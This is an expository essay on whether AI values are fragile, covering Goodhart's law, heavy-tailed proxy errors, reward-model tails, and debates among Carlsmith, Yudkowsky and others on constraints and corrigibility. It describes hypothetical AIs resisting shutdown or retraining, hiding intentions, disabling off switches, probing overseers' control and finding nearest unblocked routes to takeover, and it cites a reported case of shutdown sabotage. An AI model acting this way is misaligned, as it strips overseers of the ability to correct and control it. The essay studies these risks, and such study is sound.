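The comparison with faces has a weakness. A program that generates portraits is trained to produce images like the ones it learned from, so it mostly produces typical faces, whereas a system that optimizes its values looks for the outcome with the highest score. The equivalent for faces would be to search for the image that a program rates as most face-like.

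Researchers have run similar searches on image-recognition networks. When they freely adjust an image to activate part of a network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise that means nothing to a person, and they usually need to add constraints to get something recognizable. A network may classify ordinary photographs very well and still give its highest score to an image that no person would recognize. Good portraits are therefore evidence that a system can learn a complicated concept accurately enough for ordinary cases, but much weaker evidence that the concept will remain accurate when a system searches for the highest score.

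One defender of Grace's view thought the problem was the training data, because still photographs contain too little information for a network to learn the concepts people use. He predicted that a network would learn roughly the same concept of a tree as people have if it could also touch objects, hear sounds and see how the world responded to its actions.

His opponent accepted this for trees but not for values. People mostly agree about what a tree is but disagree much more about values. Knowing about trees helps a system predict what it will see, but it could predict the world very well without using any concept of what is good. The opponent also doubted that anyone could check whether the system had learned the right concept.

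They also disagreed about the standard of evidence. The defender predicted what would probably happen, while his opponent wanted a way to verify it in advance. An engineer building the world's largest bridge wouldn't rely on smaller bridges of the same design having stayed up. By that standard, impressive portraits could never show that a system's values were safe to optimize, though they might still be evidence that a good outcome was more likely.

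The defender conceded that freezing a system's learned values and then greatly increasing its abilities was reasonably likely to go badly, and this matters for the four premises. He expected less trouble because he assumed the system would keep learning as its abilities grew. His optimism here depended on continued correction as well as on how accurately the system had initially learned its values.

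### Fragility as a measure of sensitivity

A reviewer of Grace's 2019 argument objected that she and her critics were debating an incomplete question. Fragility is how much the value of the final outcome changes when the motivations that shape it change. Measuring it requires specifying both the change in motivations (the perturbation) and the process that turns motivations into outcomes (the dynamics).

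The loss from optimizing slightly wrong values depends on how the error is distributed across outcomes, not only on its average size. Suppose the system's values, U, differ from the correct values, V, by at most 2 points at every outcome on a 100-point scale. The outcome with the highest U is then at most 4 points worse than the best one, however hard the system searches. But if U is exactly right about a million outcomes and gives a terrible one the highest score, the same search picks the terrible one. The loss is then far greater than in the first case, even though the average error is far smaller.

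How strongly a system optimizes matters as much as the error in its values. Flawed values that would be fairly safe in a system that optimizes only mildly may do great harm in one that always takes the highest-scoring option. The society around the system matters too. The reviewer suggested that recommendation algorithms might have done less damage in a society already good at managing the effects of such technology. Two people considering the same error may therefore disagree about whether human values are fragile if one imagines a single unopposed maximizer and the other imagines many systems under human supervision.

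Another researcher thought the definition could leave out most of the dynamics. He would first work out which states of the world a system could reach, then check whether the reachable state with the highest U is also close to the best on V. He sketched how this might work near an ideal world. Suppose V falls by 100x² + 0.01y², where x and y are the changes in two features of that world. A change of 0.5 in x lowers V by 25, while the same change in y lowers it by 0.0025. If the system can change only y, even a fairly large mistake about the ideal value of y does little harm. If it can also change x, a mistake of the same size about x lowers V by 10,000 times as much.

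## The case that a flawed goal and a flawed constraint fail differently

Someone who wants to be rich but refuses to steal has both a goal and a constraint. The goal ranks actions by their outcomes, while the constraint rules some actions out regardless of outcome. Carlsmith grants value fragility for long-term goals, but thinks a small error in a constraint is much less dangerous than a small error in those goals.

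### Sovereign AI and AI that follows instructions

Yudkowsky describes two ways to make a very powerful AI safe. One is to build a "sovereign", with values so exactly right that people could let it reshape the future and never correct it. The other is to build a "corrigible" AI, which has imperfect values but somehow doesn't take over. Carlsmith wants something close to a corrigible AI, one that follows instructions without "going rogue", his term for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, stopping people from changing its values, or taking over the world.

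Even a perfect sovereign would go rogue in this sense. If it wanted the best possible future and could easily seize control, it would have a reason to do so, since people make mistakes and fight one another. The resulting future might be very good, but people would no longer control it. Carlsmith would rather use capable AI to help people through the next stages of AI development, including deciding whether to build a sovereign at all. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better target for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail.

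The AI that Carlsmith has in mind judges actions directly. A person who wanted to minimize lying would tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow, while a person who simply refuses to lie won't tell today's lie even if five more follow. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions in Carlsmith's sense shuts down when told to, even though it will then follow no further instructions. An AI that tried to maximize the number of instructions it followed would have a reason to stay on.

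People will still want AI to pursue distant results, such as making money over the next ten years. Carlsmith hopes the AI would do this only because someone had asked, and only in ways the instructions allowed. Another copy with different instructions would not pursue the money. He also doubts there is much commercial demand for an AI that tries to optimize the entire future of the universe.

### Recognizing cats and making the most catlike picture

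Carlsmith compares picking out the cats in a set of unfamiliar photographs with making the most catlike picture possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat may be good enough for the first task and still fail at the second.

He thinks a constraint is more like the first task. It sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and the system chooses among the acceptable ones based on its other motivations. An honest person usually makes sure that what they say is honest enough and then considers whether it is useful or kind, rather than searching for the most honest sentence possible.

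He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI might still refuse to lie in every situation that matters. People's concepts of honesty differ too. Bob and Sally may disagree about some bizarre hypothetical case, but Sally's friends can still have good reason to trust Bob.

Even an AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible might only behave strangely. Almost any long-term goal gives a system some reason to seek power, because power helps achieve it, but performing the most schmonest action available doesn't by default. Carlsmith makes an exception for cases where schmonesty is supposed to restrain another, more ambitious goal, since a gap in the concept could then leave the AI free to pursue that goal.

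Suppose an AI considers one action at a time, and one in a hundred of those actions is unacceptable. Its constraint wrongly accepts 1% of the unacceptable actions and makes no other mistakes. The AI will then do something unacceptable about once in every 10,000 choices. That might be tolerable if the worst available action were a rude email, but not if it were a takeover. Carlsmith agrees that an AI that could destroy the world has to be far more reliable than a program that recognizes cats.

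This calculation assumes that unacceptable actions come up by chance. A flawed goal does damage because the system pursues it, whereas a flawed constraint does damage only when the system encounters a case that the constraint handles wrongly. This might happen because a rare situation arises, or because the system is pursuing a goal that the constraint blocks.

### When a goal pushes against a constraint

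Now suppose the AI ranks its plans by how well they serve a goal, and the best ones all break the rules. It goes down the list and takes the first plan that its constraint accepts. If the constraint's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that an unacceptable plan gets through depends heavily on how many there are:

| Unacceptable plans ranked above the best acceptable one | Constraint misses 1 in 100 | Constraint misses 1 in 10,000 |
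|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So a constraint that works well in a system with few options can be almost useless in one with many. The problem is less severe if the constraint's mistakes are correlated. For example, if every dangerous plan involves disabling the off switch, a constraint that reliably recognizes this step will block all of them, however many there are.

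Researchers call this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from any outcome in which it does so, and it switches to cocaine. They ban every known drug, and it begins to invent a new one. After further bans, it considers paying humans to administer heroin, then advertising to persuade people to take it voluntarily. The programmers ban that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

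*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why each replacement resembles the plan before it. The AI was attempting the banned behaviour because that behaviour scored highly, so a very similar behaviour will probably score highly too, and may be just as dangerous.

Arbital's article predicts this problem when a system searches a domain too complicated for anyone to list the alternatives, and nobody has fully specified what is valuable in that domain. The problem doesn't arise in noughts and crosses, where a program told to avoid the centre square can't find an equivalent square that the programmer overlooked, because the board has only nine squares and the programmer can check them all. The article recommends giving the AI a list of approved strategies instead of a list of forbidden ones.

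The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this in the comments but drew a different lesson. He thought a design that maximizes a simple goal minus some penalties was obviously doomed, so sensible developers would build something else. He added that an AI that doesn't pursue an explicitly defined goal might never have the problem. The reply was that advanced systems probably would end up maximizing something over a wide range of options, whatever their designers intended.

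Carlsmith regards the nearest unblocked strategy as perhaps the central difficulty for corrigible AI. He points out that the problem can arise even when the constraint is neither strange nor inaccurate, because if an AI has an enormous number of ways to take over, some of them may comply with even the best human moral rules. He therefore wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as what it is willing to do. Better security and monitoring would move the system up a few rows in the table.

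The strength of a constraint matters as well as its accuracy. Suppose an AI values the best acceptable option at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. With no constraint, it would attempt a takeover only if the chance of success were above 90%. If the AI's dislike of going rogue took 8 points off the value of any attempt, the chance would have to be above 98%. If it took off 15 points, the AI wouldn't attempt a takeover even if success were certain, unless it found a route that didn't trigger the dislike.

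Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that an AI's attempt to take over would almost certainly succeed and that a suitable route would exist. If so, even a slight preference for taking over would be enough to make the AI try. For less capable systems, he expects the risk of failure and the AI's dislike of going rogue to matter much more.

Carlsmith argues against making an AI's dislike of breaking a constraint infinite, because an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with the tiny chance that a sentence would count as a lie. It could also get stuck when every option breaks some absolute ban. He concludes that constraints need a finite weight, large enough to outweigh the benefits of seeking power and small enough to leave the AI useful.

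### How a wrong goal leads to resisting correction

The rule that people may change the goal will get in the way of almost any long-term goal. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins with an old joke about a man who is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. The joke works because a man who liked spinach would have nothing to complain about. But most people would refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder, because they judge the pill by the values they have now.

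An AI with a sincere but mistaken goal would judge a correction in the same way. The system in the boredom example scores its repetitive plan at 10 million and the varied plan at 6 million. If the programmers repaired it, it would choose the varied plan. By its present values, the repair would therefore lose 4 million points, and preventing the repair would be worth up to that much.

Arbital's brain-scanning AI stopped listening to people once it was certain of its goal, but uncertainty doesn't necessarily help even while it lasts. *Corrigibility*, an encyclopedia entry, describes an AI that is unsure only whether a particular opiate or a particular stimulant gives people the most pleasure. If people resist the opiate, the AI may try the stimulant, but it would still resist being switched off, because neither hypothesis allows for people wanting no drugs at all.

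Carlsmith notes that even an AI with perfect long-term values would have a reason to stop people from changing them, so the motive to resist doesn't come from the error. But the error makes the resistance disastrous, because the AI is then protecting a goal that people have good reason to correct.

Evidence that AI systems already resist correction for this reason is disputed. Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that an AI had sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, and presented this as support for the prediction that goal-directed systems would protect themselves. A reader commenting on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints parts of the supplement, objected that the researcher Neel Nanda had investigated and found the models mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. A system can keep running because it is confused,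 without having a goal that a shutdown would frustrate.

### Does the problem become adversarial?

Arbital's AI can switch from heroin to cocaine without understanding why the programmers objected, even though the switch may look cunning. The article makes a similar point with a hypothetical early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid this, it might move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. A neutral search can find a way around a rule without representing the difference between what the rule forbids and what it was meant to prevent.

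That changes once the AI expects people to interfere. The plan with the highest U may then include hiding its intentions or disabling the off switch. To find such a plan, the AI has to model its overseers and look for weaknesses in their control. That search is adversarial, even though the AI has no ill will toward anyone and started from an honest mistake.

So the first three premises of the argument may need only a neutral search. The fourth, that nobody corrects the system in time, can also hold without an adversarial search, because the system may act too quickly or people may not notice the damage, as with the heavy water in Manheim's example. But if people are watching and able to intervene, a catastrophe probably requires the system to work against them at some stage.

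Carlsmith's distinction matters here because a system that strongly refuses to deceive or resist people might never begin the adversarial search, even if its goal gives it a reason to. People could then discover the wrong goal and fix it.

### Whether restraint would last

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this kind of restraint would last in a very capable system. They argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare AI training to evolution, which gave people a desire for sex that reliably led to children until people invented contraception. That new option changed the result without anyone trying to deceive evolution. A constraint an AI learned while it had few options might fail in the same way.

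Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but denies that the change in situation has to be so large. Developers could increase a system's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before trusting it with riskier work and the new options that come with it.

Developers could also continue training a system on the work it actually does, with other AI systems helping to judge the results. If they check a random sample of its tasks and the system can't tell which ones, the unchecked tasks, where it might misbehave undetected, would look just like the ones it trains on. Carlsmith presents both methods as possibilities. They depend on developers being patient enough to use them and on the AI not pretending to be well behaved during training. He says the possibility of such pretense worries him a great deal.

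He also thinks the contraception example shows less than it seems to. New technology might reveal that an AI's favourite world differs from ours, which he already expects, but the example doesn't show whether the AI would also stop refusing to seize power.

Yudkowsky has another reason to expect capable systems to drop their constraints. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. A refusal to lie today that leads to five lies tomorrow looks inconsistent if judged by the total number of lies. Carlsmith replies that an agent can rank its options consistently at each moment even if its priorities change from one moment to the next. He adds that such losses may be small in practice. A person who wants to succeed will often gain more from a course in public speaking than from making their preferences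 perfectly consistent.

He does accept a more ordinary version of the worry. An AI that obeys the law will sometimes make less money than one that breaks it and gets away with it, so any process that rewards the AI for making money will put some pressure on its respect for the law.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought this conflict was a reason to choose a different design. An AI with a difficult task and a set of constraints would still steer toward the task, and might treat a person's power to stop it as an obstacle. The reader preferred to make keeping people in control the AI's main goal, so that following instructions would be part of what it was trying to achieve. But the AI might get this goal slightly wrong and optimize it hard. The reader hoped that an AI with roughly this goal would want to correct its remaining mistakes, but wasn't sure this would work reliably.

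Carlsmith says people have at least sketched an argument that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless outcomes, but he has seen no similar argument that a slightly different constraint, which produced identical behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic attempt to gain power. He points out that AI systems often behave well in conditions they weren't trained on, even though they may work strangely inside. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on very capable AI whose motives nobody understands. He hopes that moderately capable systems will follow instructions about as well as those of late 2025 did, and will help people find a safer approach before anyone builds superintelligence.

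### What extreme fragility would mean for people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the argument that values are fragile proves too much. The best justification he has found for it is extremal Goodhart, which, as usually stated, sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ for it to apply. If it applies to an AI with slightly wrong values, it seems to apply to other people too.

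Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one of wonderful experiences that aren't real. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who focus on preventing suffering, agree on many everyday questions. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of pleasure to produce. At the limit, people couldn't trust their own future selves, because reading a book might slightly change their values.

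Carlsmith doesn't believe this extreme conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that filled it with paperclips. But he doesn't think the comparison refutes fragility, since AI systems may differ from people much more than people differ from one another. If the argument gives absurd results for people, its supporters need to explain why AI is different. Results that are merely worrying would be a reason to worry about powerful people too.

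He also agrees with Grace's critics that people with different values can live together partly because nobody is strong enough to overrule everyone else. But a world with many powerful AI systems wouldn't automatically have this advantage. If one system wanted only staples and another only thumbtacks, a balance of power between them would do people little good unless people also had enough power to protect what they cared about.

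A commenter thought this still made other agents' values sound too threatening. He argued that if adding powerful agents with different values always made a person worse off, population growth would too, since each newcomer reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet he doubted he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in a world of 8 billion. He acknowledged that AI systems might be different if they were warlike or naturally sided with one another against humans.

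Carlsmith separates the question of whether values are fragile from the question of whether people would agree after enough reflection on them. Suppose Alice thinks boredom is an important part of human values and Ben doesn't. If reflection would bring them to the same view, each could trust the other to reflect and then shape the future, however fragile values are. If they would never agree but values are robust, Alice might still find Ben's ideal future almost as good as her own. A small initial difference becomes disastrous only if it survives reflection and extreme optimization magnifies it.

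An AI with slightly wrong values might likewise correct its own error if it reflects on those values before acting on a large scale, and if a wide range of starting points leads to the same conclusions. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this because the world corrects false beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct values. Someone who is wrong about where a wall is will walk into it, but nothing similar happens to someone who values the wrong thing. Carlsmith replies that this is just as true of people. He considers the assumption that people would all converge unproven and rather convenient, and even if they did, an AI that started further away might not.

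## How the size of rare errors changes the outcome

A long search tends to find the options that a system overrates most, so the result depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about one in 3.5 million is above 5, and only about one in 10²³ is above 10. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x², one error in 100 is above 10, and one in a million is above 1,000. The normal distribution is light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, while the second distribution is heavy-tailed.

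### When errors are independent of true value

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out how much the tail of the error distribution matters. They model an option's score as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. They assume that X is independent of V, so good and bad options have the same chance of any given error. They model optimization as discarding every option that scores below a threshold t, then raising t.

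If the errors are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average may rise at first, but it eventually returns to what it was before any selection:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

The exact conditions are slightly stricter than the words "light" and "heavy" suggest. For V to keep growing, the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, must shrink to zero as t grows. For V to return to its average, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Exponentially distributed errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy, satisfy neither condition.

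When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from an enormous error and an ordinary true value. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have $10 billion between them, one is probably a billionaire and the other has ordinary savings. Height is light-tailed, so two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall.

When errors follow the 1/x² rule and the threshold is 1,000, an option with a true value of 3 is only about 0.6% more likely to pass than an option with a true value of 0, because it needs an error of 997 instead of 1,000 and the two are almost equally likely. With normal errors and a threshold of 10, the better option is more than 100 billion times as likely to pass.

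Thomas and Kwa call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. They replied that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses the ability to do one task after training on another, and not to suggest a global catastrophe. When errors are independent of true value, selecting options that score above a threshold can't lower the average true value. Among options with the same error, the threshold removes those with the lowest true values, so the average either rises or stays the same.

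The average option might itself be a catastrophe, and the tail of the error doesn't determine whether it is. The paper points out that random behaviour by a weak system does little harm, because people can go on with their lives, whereas a superintelligent system that brought about a random future might leave the world in a random state permanently. The theorem predicts no gain if the average option leaves the world roughly as it is, but the loss of nearly everything if that option is a random rearrangement of the world.

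### A rare error of fixed size

A rare error can also do temporary damage. Suppose V follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about almost every option, but it overrates one option in a million, chosen at random, by 100 points. A system that takes the highest score gets these average results:

| Options searched | Expected number of flawed options | True value of the winner |
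|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 million | 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 3.2 |

A search of 1,000 options almost never includes a flawed one. A search of three million usually includes a few, and one of them always wins, so the system is in effect choosing the best of about three. A search of a billion includes about 1,000 flawed options. All of them get the same 100-point bonus, so it doesn't affect which of them wins, and the system picks the best of the 1,000. The outcome recovers, but only through a much larger search, and a search of a billion options without errors would find one worth about 6.1.

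An unbounded heavy tail prevents the recovery, because a longer search keeps finding larger errors. If errors follow the 1/x² rule, the largest error among a million options averages about 1,770 and the second largest about 890. The best true value is only about 4.9, so the option with the largest error almost always wins. The gap between the two largest errors grows in a longer search, while the best true value hardly changes.

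The recovery also requires the flawed options to be as good as the others on average. If their average value were −50 instead of 0, they would still score about 50, and every large search would select one of them. The highest-scoring of a billion options would be worth about −47.

### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether U and V remain correlated among the highest-scoring options. The correlation disappears in the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, which makes further optimization useless, and becomes negative in the *strong* form, which makes it harmful.

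Suppose V is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, selection raises the average V to about 0.9, and raising the threshold further keeps it there, which is the weak form. If the errors follow a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution such as the 1/x² rule), the average V rises and then falls back to 0.5 as the threshold increases, which is the strong form. In that case, too much optimization is worse than a moderate amount but no worse than none.

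When V and the errors are both normal, the correlation among top scorers also fades, but very slowly, and V keeps growing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can be when errors are heavy-tailed. If U and V have an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can overstate the danger, as it does in one of their own examples, where V is also heavy-tailed but less so than the error. There it predicts that selection becomes counterproductive when it keeps fewer than one option in 256, but this actually happens at about one in four million.

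They also construct a case where the average V falls without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of V, but the worse an option is, the heavier the tail of its error. Stronger selection therefore favours worse and worse options. This result requires dropping the assumption that errors are independent of true value.

### When errors depend on true value

Even light-tailed errors can cause trouble when they depend on V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary options, those with V between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. An option can score 10 by being worth 10 or by being ordinary and having an error of at least 9. Both are very unlikely, but the first is far less likely, so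 nearly all options with very high scores are ordinary. The average V therefore stops growing as the score threshold rises. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the limit is actually 1, because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than an option worth 0, and at high thresholds that difference determines which ordinary options pass.

This happens because the proxy is exactly right about the best options. If it made the same errors on them as on ordinary options, some of them would also get very high scores, and the average V would keep growing.

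The result can be worse than average if bad options have more variable errors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that when errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on the true value V, very strong selection ends up at whatever level of V has the most variable errors, even if that is the worst level. In their simulations, where errors became more variable as V fell, longer searches in some cases reduced the true value of the winner. In one of these cases, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of about 83%.

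Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to a language model that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, and both sets of scores are normal. Choosing between two answers then works better than taking one at random, but the best of a very large number is almost always wrong. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about

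N = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this is about 3,000 answers. In this model, if the right answers have the heavier tail, a longer search makes a right answer more likely to win.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that dependence between V and the errors doesn't change the outcome when both are light-tailed. But they prove this only for a joint normal distribution in which V varies more than the error. The average V then keeps growing while its correlation with U fades, which they call the *benign* form. In a joint normal distribution, good and bad options can differ in their average error but not in how much their errors vary, which excludes the failures found by Kwa, Gui, Yano and their colleagues.

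Majka and El-Mhamdi also study one heavy-tailed example, in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the average V falls to 0, its lowest possible value. They reserve "strong" for this kind of collapse, which is much worse than the return to average that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong.

In this example, V falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Suppose the threshold is 100. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the average V of the options that pass is about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x⁴, it is about 0.00000001. However, the threshold keeps only one option in 100 million in the second case, compared with one in 10,000 in the first. Under very strong selection, keeping the same share of options gives about the same average V with either tail.

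### Whether the strong form is the default

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down human preferences exactly, so developers train systems on an imperfect objective. Training doesn't fully achieve even that objective, because data, model size and computing power are limited. Maier and colleagues claim that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the true value. They think a thinner tail is unlikely, because the error can grow in any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

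Some error is probably inevitable, but the rest of the argument is weaker. The errors don't need a thinner tail than V for V to keep growing with U. Suppose V and the errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The errors then have the thicker tail, but V still grows by 0.2 on average for every extra point of U. Thomas and Kwa's theorem covers this case because it requires light-tailed errors but doesn't require their tails to be lighter than V's.

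An error can have many dimensions without being heavy-tailed. If it is the sum of many small, independent mistakes, it will be roughly normal. If the mistakes multiply one another, or one of them can grow without limit, the tail may be heavy. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can know in advance how heavy the tail will be, and they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. This is a reason to be cautious about strong optimization, since nobody can rule out the strong form, but it doesn't make the strong form more likely than the others.

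El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more specific reason to expect heavy tails. A deployed system changes the conditions it operates under, and this feedback can produce power laws. They simulate a recommendation algorithm that influences its users' tastes, and they choose its settings using a measure that underestimates this influence. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8. The setting that scores highest on the measure scores 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scores 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they don't regard it as compelling evidence about real systems.

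### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in *reward models*, which are networks that developers train to predict how highly people would rate a chatbot's answers. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from the original version's.

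This penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original chatbot produces an answer that scores above x with probability 1/x². A new version behaves the same way, except that one answer in 100,000 scores above a million. Its average score rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0002 because its behaviour has hardly changed. If those extreme scores are errors, people get answers of almost the same quality as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a version always exists when scores are heavy-tailed, but they don't claim training would usually find it.

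*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers that have become far more likely than they were. In the example above, the order-2 version of this measure would be about 4.6 instead of less than 0.0002. The experiments include heavy-tailed rewards that the researchers constructed, so the results don't show how common such rewards are.

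Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because of an outlier, though one standard test was consistent with a light tail.

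Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best sequence scored about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3 for the chatbot's ordinary text. A chatbot that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search therefore found no way to get a very high average score with a small KL divergence.

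These results suggest that the two reward models are light-tailed, but they can't rule out very rare errors. If one sequence in a million had an error of +100, a random sample of 30,000 would contain no such sequence about 97% of the time. Earlier research had also found that optimizing too hard against small reward models makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

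They also measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors. They argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because otherwise a heavy tail in V would have to cancel out a heavy tail in the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think this cancellation could happen in practice. Suppose people rate plans from 0 to 10, and a few plans rated 9 would do harm worth −10,000. The ratings would look unremarkable, but the errors for those plans would be larger than 10,000.

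Future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks and receives its profit as a reward. Developers could cap the reward, but the system would then have no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

The shape of the score distribution can also be misleading, because a system that picks the highest-scoring answer uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every positive score with its logarithm can turn a heavy tail into a light one without changing which answer the system picks. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead stretches high scores before estimating how heavy the tail is. It converts each score between 0 and 1 to 1 ÷ (1 − score), so 0.999 becomes 1,000.

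Gui and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often the highest-ranked answers were correct. They used public data with 32 answers to each prompt, covering 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. Failures among the top-ranked answers were rare, and all were in code generation.

They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each of a set of maths problems. When the reward models could see the question, none showed a statistically clear decline in the accuracy of its choices as the number of answers grew. When one of them saw only the answers to a set of harder problems, its choices were most accurate with 4 answers to choose from and about 6 percentage points less accurate with 256.

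Tests with a few hundred options can miss a heavy tail. In simulations with up to 512 options, Gui and colleagues found that results under one mildly heavy-tailed error distribution improved steadily as the number of options grew, although their theorem implies that the results must eventually return to average. They also prove that if a reward model is wrong only about the top one-millionth of answers, the error can change the average result of choosing among 256 answers by at most 0.026% of the full range of true values. The error could have a large effect only on a search of around a million answers or more.

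## What "slightly wrong" has to mean for the loss to be large

A system whose values are off by at most 2 points at every outcome chooses an outcome at most 4 points worse than the best one, as in the earlier example. But a system that is badly wrong about a single outcome may choose that outcome. Both have slightly wrong values, but in different senses, so the size of the loss depends on how one measures the closeness of U and V.

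### When the error is small everywhere

The reassuring case is the one where U differs from V by at most e at every outcome. Call the best outcome by true value b, and the outcome the system chooses c. Then:

1. V(c) ≥ U(c) − e, because U overrates c by at most e.
2. U(c) ≥ U(b), because the system chose c over b.
3. U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because U underrates b by at most e.

Together these give V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2e, so optimizing U loses at most 2e in V. This bound doesn't depend on the number of options, so it is the same for a search over a trillion outcomes as for a search over ten.

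The loss can reach the limit. Suppose a traveller looks for the warmest town using thermometers that are off by up to one degree. If the warmest town is at 30 °C and its thermometer reads 29, it ties with a town at 28 °C whose thermometer also reads 29, and the traveller may pick the colder town and lose two degrees. The loss is never more than the error at c minus the error at b. Errors about other outcomes do no harm unless they change which outcome ranks first.

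This also means that a system that could have produced the baseline will choose something worth at least the baseline minus 2e. In the toy power grid described earlier, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and an arbitrary world is worth 0, so the error would have to reach 1.95 somewhere before such a system could lose half the baseline's value.

### Small compared with what

The 2e limit requires U and V to be on the same scale. Doubling every U doesn't change the system's choices, but it changes the error at almost every outcome. An error that looks small on one scale can be large on another.

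The queue and the concert are consistent with the limit, even though an error of 1.2 on a scale from −1 to 100 led to the worst possible behaviour. The best behaviour earns only about 0.1 per step and the worst earns −1, so the error is larger than the difference between them.

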